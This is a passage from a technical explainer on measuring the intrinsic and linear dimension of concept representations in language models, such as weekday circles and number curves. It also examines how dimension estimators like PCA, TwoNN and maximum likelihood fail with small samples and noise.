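# The intrinsic dimension of concept representations in language models: weekdays, months and numbers

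## What does it mean for a concept to occupy one or two dimensions?

Language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Claude turn text into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and do all their computation on those vectors. In most current models, each vector has thousands of entries. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have found that when they change only the weekday in a sentence, the vectors appear to move around a circle. Months seem to behave the same way, and numbers and counts seem to follow more complicated curves. The intrinsic dimension of a concept's representation is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one because a single angle specifies a position, as one coordinate does on any curve, while a surface requires two. Other counts are also called dimension, and papers on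 the subject differ in which one they mean.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in a transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Both parts take a linear projection of the token's current vector as input and add their result back to that vector:

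$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

This running total is called the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token and one layer.

If we rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect the 312th coordinate to mean anything by itself. Rotation leaves distances, angles and shapes unchanged, and it must also leave any useful measure of dimension unchanged.

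The smallest GPT-2 uses vectors of 768 numbers (*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, two open models used repeatedly in research on weekdays, both use vectors of 4,096 numbers (*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, 2024). The larger Llama 3 models use 8,192 and 16,384 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). More recent models are not always wider. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists a width of 5,120.

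Some new designs also make the width harder to state. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the Pro version a width of 7,168, but the model's residual stream carries four vectors of that width for every token, or 28,672 numbers. Each layer works on a weighted mix of the four, which is again 7,168 wide. Anyone who looks for a circle in that model has to say whether they measured the full residual stream or the mix.

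### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

The ambient dimension is the number of entries in an activation vector, which is 4,096 for any set of activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The linear dimension of a set is the smallest number of orthogonal directions needed to contain it after subtracting its mean. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables needed to specify a position on the set. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) drew the same three-way distinction for recordings from animal brains.

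In the table below, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular vectors of length one, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $r$ and $c$ are constants.

| Shape | Its points | Intrinsic | Linear | Ambient (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | $b + t\,u$ | 1 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Circle | $b + r(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v)$ | 1 | 2 | 4,096 |
| Helix | $b + r(\cos t\,u + \sin t\,v) + c\,t\,w$ | 1 | 3 | 4,096 |
| Filled disc | $b + s(\cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v)$, with $s$ from 0 to $r$ | 2 | 2 | 4,096 |

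A point on a circle can move only clockwise or counter-clockwise, so one number is enough to give its position, and the circle's intrinsic dimension is one. Its linear dimension is two because no straight line contains a circle. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, uses the circle to illustrate the rule that intrinsic dimension never exceeds linear dimension, which never exceeds ambient dimension.

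The helix climbs as it turns, so it needs a third direction, but the single number $t$ still locates every point. A curve that turns at several rates at once needs two more directions for each extra rate, so its linear dimension can be large while its intrinsic dimension stays at one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents the number of characters since the last line break along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional subspace.

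The disc lies in the same plane as the circle, but locating a point inside it takes both an angle and a distance from the centre. The disc and the circle have the same linear dimension, and the circle and a straight line have the same intrinsic dimension, so distinguishing all three shapes requires both measures.

For real activations, neither number is exact, because noise spreads every shape a little in every direction. Researchers usually report linear dimension as the number of directions that account for a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic call 80% a common threshold, while *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) uses 99%. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) defines intrinsic dimension as the fewest dimensions that describe the set with minimal loss of information, which also leaves room for judgement. The linear dimension equals the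 intrinsic dimension on flat data and exceeds it on curved data. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* uses the ratio of the two as a sign of curvature, and reports that it grows towards the later layers of a model.

The weekday circle has a linear dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one, so "weekdays are two-dimensional" and "weekdays are one-dimensional" can both be true. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls the circle multi-dimensional in the linear sense, because the smallest flat space that holds it is a plane. Gurnee and colleagues use the intrinsic sense when they call their character-count curve one-dimensional, because one number locates a point on it.

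A concept can also be present more or less strongly. If the circle grows and shrinks with that strength, it sweeps out a surface, and the intrinsic dimension rises to two. Engels and colleagues saw this in GPT-2, where they describe the weekday set as perhaps best thought of as a cone, with intrinsic dimension two and linear dimension three.

Papers use different names for linear dimension. Jazayeri and Ostojic call it "embedding dimension", and Gurnee and colleagues call it "extrinsic dimension". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) usually use "ambient dimension" to mean the dimension of the flat subspace around a manifold, which can be two or three in a model of width 4,096.

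### Two sets that share the name "activation manifold"

A manifold is, roughly, a set that looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space when you zoom in far enough. "Activation manifold" can refer to two quite different sets.

The set of activations that a model produces over all text covers every topic, language, grammatical role and position. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* estimated the intrinsic dimension of this set in six models of width 768 to 2,048 and found peaks of about 19 to 22, which is 1 to 3% of the width but far more than two.

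The other set contains the activations for the values of a single concept, such as the days Monday to Sunday or the counts from 1 to 150, with everything else held as constant as possible. Bhalla and colleagues, for instance, write a template sentence with one open slot, fill the slot with different values, and collect the activations. This set can be called a concept manifold. The evidence for one or two dimensions concerns concept manifolds, not a language model's whole state.

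It also matters that the experimenter has removed most of the variation before measuring anything. The number of points sets a further limit. After their mean is subtracted, seven points span at most six directions, however wide the model, and twelve points span at most eleven. Two dimensions for seven weekday averages should therefore be compared with a possible six, which makes the result much less surprising than two out of 4,096. Gurnee and colleagues found a much stronger compression, with six directions capturing 95% of the variance in 150 averages that could have spanned 149 directions.

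### How researchers look for these shapes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers often run it on centroids, the mean activations over many prompts that share one value such as Monday, because averaging cancels much of the variation between prompts. PCA uses no labels, so a weekday circle appears in the first two components only if nothing else in the set varies more.

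A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict a quantity from activations. Engels and colleagues trained a circular probe, which maps the weekday numbered $\alpha$ to the point $(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7), \sin(2\pi\alpha/7))$. A successful probe shows that the information is present but reveals little about the shape of its representation. For example, Gurnee and colleagues predicted the character count using an ordinary linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, even though the representations of the counts do not lie on a line.

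A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises reconstruction error and the use of many directions. Each dictionary entry is a single direction, so it cannot represent a circle on its own. Engels and colleagues therefore searched for circles in groups of entries that point in similar directions.

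PCA, probes and sparse autoencoders describe activations without changing them. In patching, the researcher replaces an activation, or the part of it that lies in a chosen subspace, while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. If replacing Monday's position on the circle with Thursday's shifts the answer accordingly, the later layers depend on that position.

Steering shifts an activation by a chosen amount, often in small steps. Bhalla and colleagues steer from the Wednesday centroid towards the Thursday centroid and track the model's output probabilities along the way.

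### From single directions to sums of manifolds

Circles matter to the theory of language models because they conflict with the simplest account of how a model stores concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis each concept is one direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept is how far the activation extends along it. Engels and colleagues separate two claims in it: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a small number of these out of a very large stock. In symbols,

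$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ is a single number, zero for most concepts at any one token. The stock can be much larger than the width of the model if the directions are only nearly perpendicular. This crowding goes by the name of superposition.

Engels and colleagues dispute only the first claim. In their multi-dimensional version,

$$x = \sum_i V_i\, f_i$$

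each $f_i$ is a short vector, with two entries for a circle, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in its own small subspace. Anyone could turn two unrelated directions into a "two-dimensional feature" by bundling them together, so the definition needs a guard. A feature counts as irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail on the first ground in their example, since each can vary freely of the other. A set of dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed fails on the second. A continuous circle passes: its two coordinates satisfy $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, so one always constrains the other.

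Seven exact points at the corners of a heptagon, one for each day, are a harder case. A straight line through two neighbouring corners contains two of the seven days, and the second condition rules out this kind of concentration on a lower-dimensional piece. In practice, Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two graded scores, and they remark that a circle with its gaps filled in would score better.

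Any point in a plane is also a sum of two one-dimensional components, as a defender of single directions can point out. Engels and colleagues accept this and present their hypothesis as a stricter form of the older one. The remaining dispute is whether the two components mean anything separately. For a weekday, it is hard to say what the cosine component alone would represent.

The multi-dimensional hypothesis gives each concept a subspace and leaves open what shape the concept takes inside it. Bhalla and colleagues add the shape. In their additive mixture of manifolds an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is active at that token:

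$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for concept $i$, $m_i$ is the current value on it, $f_i$ is now the map that places that value in activation space, and $S$ is the small set of active concepts. Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension $d_i$ and lies in a flat subspace of dimension $k_i$, both much smaller than the width $d$. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. A ray and a circle both have $d_i = 1$ but differ in $k_i$, which is one for the ray and two for the circle.

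Under this model, a weekday circle of intrinsic dimension one could also sit inside an all-text set of dimension 20 or so, because the degrees of freedom of manifolds active at the same time can add up. Twenty independent circles, for example, would supply twenty. This arithmetic isn't evidence that real networks follow the model, and Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that they do. They use the sum as a case in which they can prove results, and describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

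### Seven points are not a curve

Strictly speaking, the set of seven weekday centroids has dimension zero, because each is an isolated point and no continuous variable connects Monday to Tuesday. Any finite set has dimension zero, and so does the set of all activations a model could produce from text, since the possible token sequences can be listed one by one.

A claim that weekdays lie on a curve must therefore be about more than the seven points. It may be about a path that the researcher draws through the centroids. Many paths pass through any seven points, so the claim adds information only if positions on the path between the days have a meaningful effect on the rest of the model. The claim may instead be about the cloud of thousands of individual activations, from different prompts, that surrounds the centroids. This cloud can have a measurable dimension at a given scale, but it also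 contains whatever else varied between the prompts. If it forms seven separate clumps, an estimate made inside one clump describes the variation among activations for one day, such as Monday, rather than the circle.

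## How is intrinsic dimension estimated, and how far off can the estimate be?

An estimator of intrinsic dimension takes a finite list of points and estimates the dimension of the larger set they came from. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) say that the estimate should approach the true dimension of that set as the number of points grows. A researcher can always collect more activations from ordinary text, but the number of weekday centroids is fixed at seven.

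Two families of methods are common. Linear methods estimate linear dimension by counting the directions in which the points vary. Nearest-neighbour methods estimate intrinsic dimension by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a given point. On a noise-free circle with many points, a linear method should return two and a nearest-neighbour method should return one.

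### Counting directions

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ are the variances along the principal directions. If the points lay exactly in a plane, two eigenvalues would be positive and the rest zero. In real data almost none are zero, so the researcher needs a rule for deciding which ones count toward the dimension.

The most familiar rule is a variance threshold, such as the 80% or 99% mentioned earlier. An older rule, which Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971, keeps every eigenvalue larger than some fraction of the largest one, often 5%. Other rules in the survey by Binnie and colleagues keep the eigenvalues before a sharp drop, or shuffle each column of the data separately and keep only the eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data.

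These rules can give very different estimates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the centroids of the seven weekdays had six eigenvalues accounting for 47%, 35%, 8%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the variance. An 80% threshold would give a dimension of two, and a 99% threshold would give six. The 5% rule would give five, because only the 2% share is less than a twentieth of the largest share.

The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

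$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. If they are unequal, small eigenvalues add only a little to the count, so the result is usually not a whole number, such as the 2.8 in the invented weekday example. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. The ratio never exceeds the true number of nonzero eigenvalues. The paper cites earlier work in which the leading directions, taken in the number given by the ratio, typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance. So when the participation ratio is two, a fifth or more of the variance may lie outside the best plane.

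Local PCA, which applies PCA to small neighbourhoods of the data, can also estimate intrinsic dimension. A short piece of a circle is nearly straight, so one eigenvalue dominates in each neighbourhood, and the average number of dominant eigenvalues should be one. The neighbourhoods must be small compared with the bends in the curve, which is a problem when the whole data set has seven points.

### Counting neighbours

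Nearest-neighbour methods use the relation between distance and volume. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of other points inside it. On a surface the number grows fourfold, and in a set of dimension $d$ by a factor of $2^d$. This holds if the points are scattered at random, with nearly constant density, over a region small enough to be flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, call methods that depend on this assumption "flatness-based", and most established estimators are in this group.

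Levina and Bickel turned the relation into a maximum-likelihood estimator in 2004. Take a point $x$ and let $T_j$ be the distance to its $j$-th nearest neighbour. Under the flatness assumption, a neighbour within distance $T_k$ also falls within the smaller distance $r$ with probability $(r/T_k)^d$. It follows that $\log(T_k/r)$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Averaging the logarithms over the nearer neighbours and inverting the average gives the estimate:

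$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

Using $k-2$ instead of $k-1$ in the numerator removes the bias when there are many points and many neighbours. The variance of the estimate at one point is then about $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours, the standard error is roughly 24% of the true dimension, so researchers combine the estimates from all points. Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean. MacKay and Ghahramani later showed that averaging the reciprocals and inverting the result is better justified by the likelihood, and Binnie and colleagues report that this correction helps considerably when $k$ is small.

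TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the two closest neighbours. Small neighbourhoods are flatter than large ones, and the density changes less across them. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances from a point to its first and second neighbours, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ has the cumulative distribution

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}, \qquad \mu \geq 1$$

Neither the density of the points nor the scale of the data appears in this formula. Taking logarithms gives $-\log(1-F(\mu)) = d\,\log\mu$, which is a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. The fit goes as follows:

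1. For each of the $N$ points, find $r_1$ and $r_2$ and compute $\mu$.
2. Sort the ratios from smallest to largest, and give the $i$-th one the cumulative share $F_i = i/N$.
3. Plot $-\log(1-F_i)$ against $\log\mu_i$.
4. Discard the largest ratios. The last one has $F = 1$, so its logarithm is infinite, and the ones just below it are noisy.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $d$.

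In a one-dimensional set, half of the points should have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In $d$ dimensions, the median ratio of the two distances is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. A high estimate therefore means that the second neighbour is usually hardly farther away than the first, and anything besides high dimension that makes the two distances similar will also produce a high estimate.

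Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, applied these steps to activations from Llama-3-8B and three other models. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran TwoNN separately at every layer, using 5,000 prompts to keep the result stable. They also found that the estimates correlate with those from the Levina-Bickel maximum-likelihood method. This is a useful check for coding errors but only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. As Schulte and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, TwoNN is the maximum-likelihood method with $k = 2$, so both methods depend on the same assumptions and can fail together.

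Gride, a later method from Denti and colleagues, compares more distant neighbours. It uses the ratio $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ for two chosen ranks, such as $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 4$. If the region out to $r_{n_2}$ is flat and evenly filled, $\mu^{-d}$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $n_1$ and $n_2 - n_1$, and the estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With ranks one and two, Gride is the same as TwoNN. Schulte and Rügamer ran Gride at six scales, from second against first neighbour up to 64th against 32nd. Agreement over several scales is some reason to believe the estimates. If they keep changing, the data have no single dimension at those scales.

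### Seven points on a circle

An idealised week shows how differently these methods behave on very small sets. Place seven points at equal angles on a circle of radius one. Their mean is the centre. The variance is 1/2 along each of the two axes of the plane, and there is no correlation between the axes, so the covariance matrix has two eigenvalues of 1/2 and no others. The participation ratio is

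$$\frac{(1/2+1/2)^2}{(1/2)^2+(1/2)^2} = \frac{1}{1/2} = 2$$

Variance thresholds agree. One direction explains 50%, two explain everything, and any threshold above 50% returns two.

Each day's two nearest neighbours are the day before and the day after, both at distance $2\sin(\pi/7) \approx 0.87$. The ratio of these distances, which TwoNN uses, is therefore one for every day, and its logarithm is zero. All seven points in the plot lie on a vertical line, so the slope, which is the dimension estimate, is infinite. If small irregularities made each day's second neighbour 1% farther away than its first, the maximum-likelihood version would give an estimate of about 100.

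Using more neighbours doesn't fix the estimate. The circle's true dimension is one, but the Levina-Bickel formula above gives 1.7 for the same heptagon with $k=3$, 2.5 with $k=4$, 1.9 with $k=5$ and 2.4 with $k=6$. Local PCA is also unreliable. One day and its two neighbours form a triangle whose smaller eigenvalue is 7.7% of its larger one, so the 5% rule counts two dimensions, while a 10% rule would count one. Twelve equally spaced months form flatter triangles with an eigenvalue ratio of 2.4%, so the 5% rule counts only one dimension for them, although both sets lie on the same circle.

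One reason TwoNN fails here is that the points are equally spaced, while the formula assumes they fell on the curve at random. A longer list doesn't fix this. If the representations of the numbers 1 to 150 were evenly spaced along a smooth curve, each would be nearly the same distance from the number before it as from the number after it, and TwoNN would again return a huge value. Including more distant neighbours helps in that case. For a point well inside a long, straight, evenly spaced row, the Levina-Bickel formula with 20 neighbours gives 1.2.

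The other cause is sampling error, which would remain even if the seven points had fallen at random. Each $\log\mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$ and an equal standard deviation. If the ratios were independent, an average over $N$ points would have a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 38% for seven points, 29% for twelve, 10% for a hundred and 1% for ten thousand. This approximation slightly understates the error for seven points. By exact calculation, the maximum-likelihood estimate is then 17% too high on average, and its standard deviation is about half the true dimension, so it could not reliably tell a curve from a surface.

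### A circle with an estimated dimension of 18.7

Estimates can be far off even with many points. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks on a task with a known rotational symmetry, intending to measure the dimension of what they had learned. Adly first calibrated the estimators on synthetic spheres of known dimension. Each test set had 500 points in a 32-dimensional space, with isotropic noise (equally strong in all directions) "of scale 0.05". For spheres of dimension one to eight, TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of roughly 2 to 18. It gave 18.7 for the one-dimensional sphere, a circle. The average relative error exceeded the 50% limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the study's dimension estimates.

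The error is this large because the noise is much larger than the distances between neighbouring points. On a circle of radius one, which has a circumference of 6.28, 500 random points are 0.013 apart on average, and the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.006. The phrase "scale 0.05" could define the noise in two ways. If 0.05 is the standard deviation in each of the 32 coordinates, the noise in the difference between two points has a typical length of $0.05\sqrt{2 \times 32} = 0.4$, or 64 times the distance to the nearest neighbour. If 0.05 is the typical length of the whole noise vector, the noise in the difference has a typical length of 0.07, or 11 times that distance.

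Under either definition, noise determines which points are nearest neighbours, so TwoNN mostly measured the noise. The noise fills all 32 dimensions, and random vectors in many dimensions have similar lengths, so a point's second neighbour is only slightly farther away than its first. An estimate of 18.7 corresponds to a median ratio of 1.04 between these two distances, while a circle without noise would have a median ratio of 2.

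Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, curvature at the scale of the neighbours and the high ambient dimension. Curvature can't explain the result for the circle, because over a gap of 0.013 the arc and the straight line differ in length by less than one part in 100,000. Extra coordinates distort the estimate when all of them contain noise, but not by themselves. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed a five-dimensional sphere without noise in spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions, and each of their eight estimators gave the same result in every space.

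The same noise affects linear methods differently. With a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, it raises the circle's two eigenvalues from 0.5 to 0.5025 and gives the other 30 directions a variance of 0.0025 each. The participation ratio becomes 2.3, close to the clean value of 2. But these small variances add up as the number of dimensions grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, the same noise in each coordinate would raise the participation ratio to about 238, given enough points to measure it. A method that works in 32 dimensions may therefore fail at that width.

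In a language model, the "noise" around a weekday circle comes from other differences between the prompts, not from measurement error, since the same prompt produces essentially the same activation every time. A high estimate may therefore be correct for the cloud of activations but useless as an estimate of the dimension of the weekday representation.

### Noise, curvature and the size of the neighbourhood

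Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators, varying one source of error at a time. Most of their tests used 1,000 points on a five-dimensional sphere in a ten-dimensional space, and they repeated each test on 100 fresh samples. Without noise, the errors of all eight estimators shrank towards zero as the number of points rose from 200 to 10,000, and TwoNN had little bias even with small samples.

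Adding noise changed the ranking of the methods. All the estimates rose with the noise level, and TwoNN was among the most sensitive. In a second set of tests, on 18 shapes of dimension 1 to 20, increasing the number of points from 500 to 2,000, the usual remedy for a poor estimate, brought no improvement when the data were noisy. More points make the gaps along the shape smaller, while the noise stays the same size. For a method that always uses the closest neighbours, noise then makes up more of each distance.

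The researchers varied the sphere's curvature by changing its radius from 0.01 to 100, and without noise the estimates hardly changed. A fixed number of neighbours covers the same fraction of a small sphere as of a large one, so only the scale changes. Curvature that varied from place to place did cause errors, which they demonstrated with a three-dimensional shape that had ripples of increasing frequency. With noise, the estimates were worse for a smaller sphere than for a larger one, because the error depends on how large the noise is compared with the radius.

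A larger neighbourhood reduces the effect of noise but increases the effect of curvature. In a small neighbourhood the curve is nearly straight, but the noise can be larger than the piece of curve inside it. In a large neighbourhood the noise is small relative to the curve, but the curve bends, so the flatness assumption fails. The survey calls this the noise-curvature dilemma. For Adly's circle, with noise of 0.05 in each coordinate, useful distances would have to be well above 0.4 and well below the radius of one, which leaves hardly any range. About 64 of the 500 points lie within 0.4 of a given point along the circle, so even Gride's comparison of the 64th neighbour with the 32nd would only just begin to reach distances where noise matters less.

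In most methods, the user chooses the neighbourhood size, and the estimate depends on that choice. On the clean five-dimensional sphere, the estimates from local PCA rose as the neighbourhood grew from 5 to 750 points, while the maximum-likelihood estimates fell. Both were stable at about 20 to 50 neighbours. The survey recommends trying a wide range of sizes and looking for a stretch over which the estimate is stable. Binnie and colleagues also warn that the best settings for one benchmark data set often fail on others.

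Some researchers have given up on recovering the true dimension of noisy data and instead report an "effective dimension", the number of coordinates that describes the data adequately at a chosen scale. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that the term has no standard definition. Reporting an effective dimension is reasonable as long as the researchers report the scale too.

### High dimensions and small samples

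When the true dimension is high, nearest-neighbour methods err in the other direction and underestimate it. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a ball of radius one, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is about $10{,}000^{-1/d}$ away. That distance is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.01 in two and 0.63 in twenty. Around points away from the centre, a neighbourhood as large as 0.63 extends past the edge of the ball, where there are no points. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than $r^d$, which lowers the estimate.

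Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested eight estimators on spheres of dimension 2 to 20, with 1,000 points each. Five of them, including TwoNN and maximum likelihood, underestimated the dimension by more as the true dimension rose. Schulte and Rügamer extended the comparison to much higher dimensions and found that the gap keeps widening. Many papers therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds. Such estimates can still be used to compare two sets if the bias is similar in both, but Schulte and Rügamer dispute that it is similar across the layers of a network.

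Overestimation and underestimation can affect the same data set, and the estimate alone doesn't show which error is larger. An estimate of 12 could come from a noisy curve, which has dimension one, or from a noiseless set of dimension 20. For concept manifolds, where the suspected dimension is one or two, overestimation from noise is the greater risk. It is harder to say which risk is greater for activations from all kinds of text.

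The table shows some of the estimates that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux obtained for three standard real data sets, none of them from language models. The estimates give an idea of the spread. Curvature-adjusted PCA is a variant of local PCA that allows for bending.

| Data set | Points | Coordinates | Expected dimension | TwoNN | Maximum likelihood | Local PCA | Curvature-adjusted PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
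| Images of a sculpted face | 698 | 4,096 | 3 | 3.49 | 4.34 | 10.05 | 25.71 |
| Handwritten digit 1 | 6,742 | 784 | 8 to 11 | 12.98 | 8.97 | 15.41 | 84.66 |
| Spoken letters | 6,240 | 616 | 16 to 22 | 9.11 | 14.29 | 34.44 | 54.22 |

The face images are the best test of the three because we know what varied between them: two camera angles and one lighting angle. They also have as many coordinates as an activation from Llama-3.1-8B. TwoNN's estimate was close to three. Curvature-adjusted PCA, which had been almost exact on clean synthetic shapes with 2,000 points, was wrong by a factor of more than eight. According to the survey, thousands of small eigenvalues add up and distort the estimates of PCA-based methods. For the digits and letters, the expected dimension is itself a consensus among researchers, so those rows show disagreement between methods more than error.

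Linear dimension has a sampling problem as well. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio from $P$ activations with $Q$ coordinates is too low, and that for large values it follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

If the true dimension is 50 and the width is 4,096, the estimate is about 33 from a sample of 100 activations and about 49 from a sample of 10,000. So the estimate can rise just because the researcher added prompts.

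The error comes from comparing samples with themselves. The sum of squared eigenvalues in the denominator is an average of squared inner products over all pairs of activations, including pairs that match an activation with itself. The inner products of these self-pairs are large whatever the shape of the data. Self-pairs make up a larger share of the total in a small sample, which inflates the denominator and lowers the ratio. The corrected estimator averages only over combinations of different samples, in both the numerator and the denominator. Subtracting the mean involves combinations of four samples, so the method needs at least four points. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

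In a synthetic test with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes. Chun and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, but it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the same way. Correcting for the number of coordinates made hardly any difference, because the researchers could observe all 4,096.

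The correction assumes that the data are a sample from a larger population. This holds for sentences but not for weekdays, because the seven days are the whole population. The prompts are still a sample, though, and the noise they leave in each day's centroid can distort the ratio. For noisy data, the same paper offers a version that needs two measurements of each item, with independent errors. A researcher could get these for weekdays by splitting the prompts in half and computing a centroid for each day from each half.

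The corrected ratio also has a local form, which uses only points within a chosen radius. In a synthetic test with strong noise, the local form recovered the true intrinsic dimension as the radius shrank, while TwoNN greatly overestimated it. The local form needs at least four points, which is easy to meet in a large data set. On the seven-day circle, however, each day's neighbours come in pairs, so the smallest neighbourhood with at least four points contains five of the seven days, which is too many to be local.

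### From 7 points to 10,000

The table below applies these results to the sample sizes in studies of concepts. The last column gives the approximate relative standard error of TwoNN, $1/\sqrt{N}$, which applies only to randomly sampled, noise-free and locally flat data.

| Points | Typical set | Linear methods | Nearest-neighbour methods | Sampling error of TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Weekday centroids | Usable; at most 6 | Not usable | 38% |
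| 12 | Month centroids | Usable; at most 11 | Not usable | 29% |
| 100 | Centroids of numbers or counts | Usable | Rough check with 20 or so neighbours; TwoNN fails on even spacing | 10% |
| 10,000 | Single activations | Usable, with the correction for high values | Usable over a range of scales | 1% |

With 10,000 single activations, the clumping described earlier is a bigger problem than sampling error. If weekday activations form seven separate clumps of about 1,430 points each, even the 64th nearest neighbour of a Monday activation is another Monday activation. TwoNN and Gride would then not detect the circle at any scale that Schulte and Rügamer used.

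Centroids avoid this problem. Suppose, as in the example above, the circle has radius one and the noise in the difference between two activations has length 0.4. Averaging over 100 independent prompts per day reduces the noise to 0.04, while neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. The arrangement of the days is then easy to see, but the seven remaining points are too few for any estimator of intrinsic dimension.

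This is largely why studies of weekdays, months and numbers mostly name a shape in advance and test how well it fits. Such a test can use the order of the values, which the estimators ignore. Seven days can go round a loop in 360 orders, if rotations and reflections count as the same. If every order were equally likely, the days would appear in calendar order one time in 360. For twelve months the chance is about one in 20 million. PCA doesn't use the labels, so finding the calendar order in its first two components is real evidence of a loop, even though we learn almost nothing from running TwoNN on the same seven points.

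Methods that use the labels can fit a shape that the representations don't have. A linear probe can map seven points in general position in a space of thousands of dimensions exactly onto any seven targets, including a heptagon with the days in scrambled order. Testing the probe on new prompts isn't enough to rule this out, because a probe trained on the scrambled week will also work on new prompts as long as the seven days form separate clumps. Two other tests are more informative. One limits how freely the probe can stretch the space and compares how well it fits the calendar order and scrambled orders. The other leaves one day out of training and checks whether the probe places it in the right gap. Supervised multidimensional scaling, which fits shapes specified in advance, needs the same kind of check.

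## What dimension do estimators find for ordinary text, layer by layer?

Nearest-neighbour estimators need thousands of points, which ordinary text can provide. A researcher can run many unrelated passages through a model, take one activation per passage at each layer, and estimate the dimension of each layer's set. In most transformers studied so far, the estimated dimension rises in the early layers and falls later. Its peak is usually a few tens at most, although the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

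### Where the rise-and-fall profile comes from

Ansuini and colleagues described a hump of this kind in image classifiers in 2019. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found it in transformers, although the main models they studied didn't process text. They ran TwoNN on ESM-2, a family of models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and on Image GPT, which generates images one patch of colour at a time. They averaged the vectors over all the tokens in each protein or image, so that each became one point.

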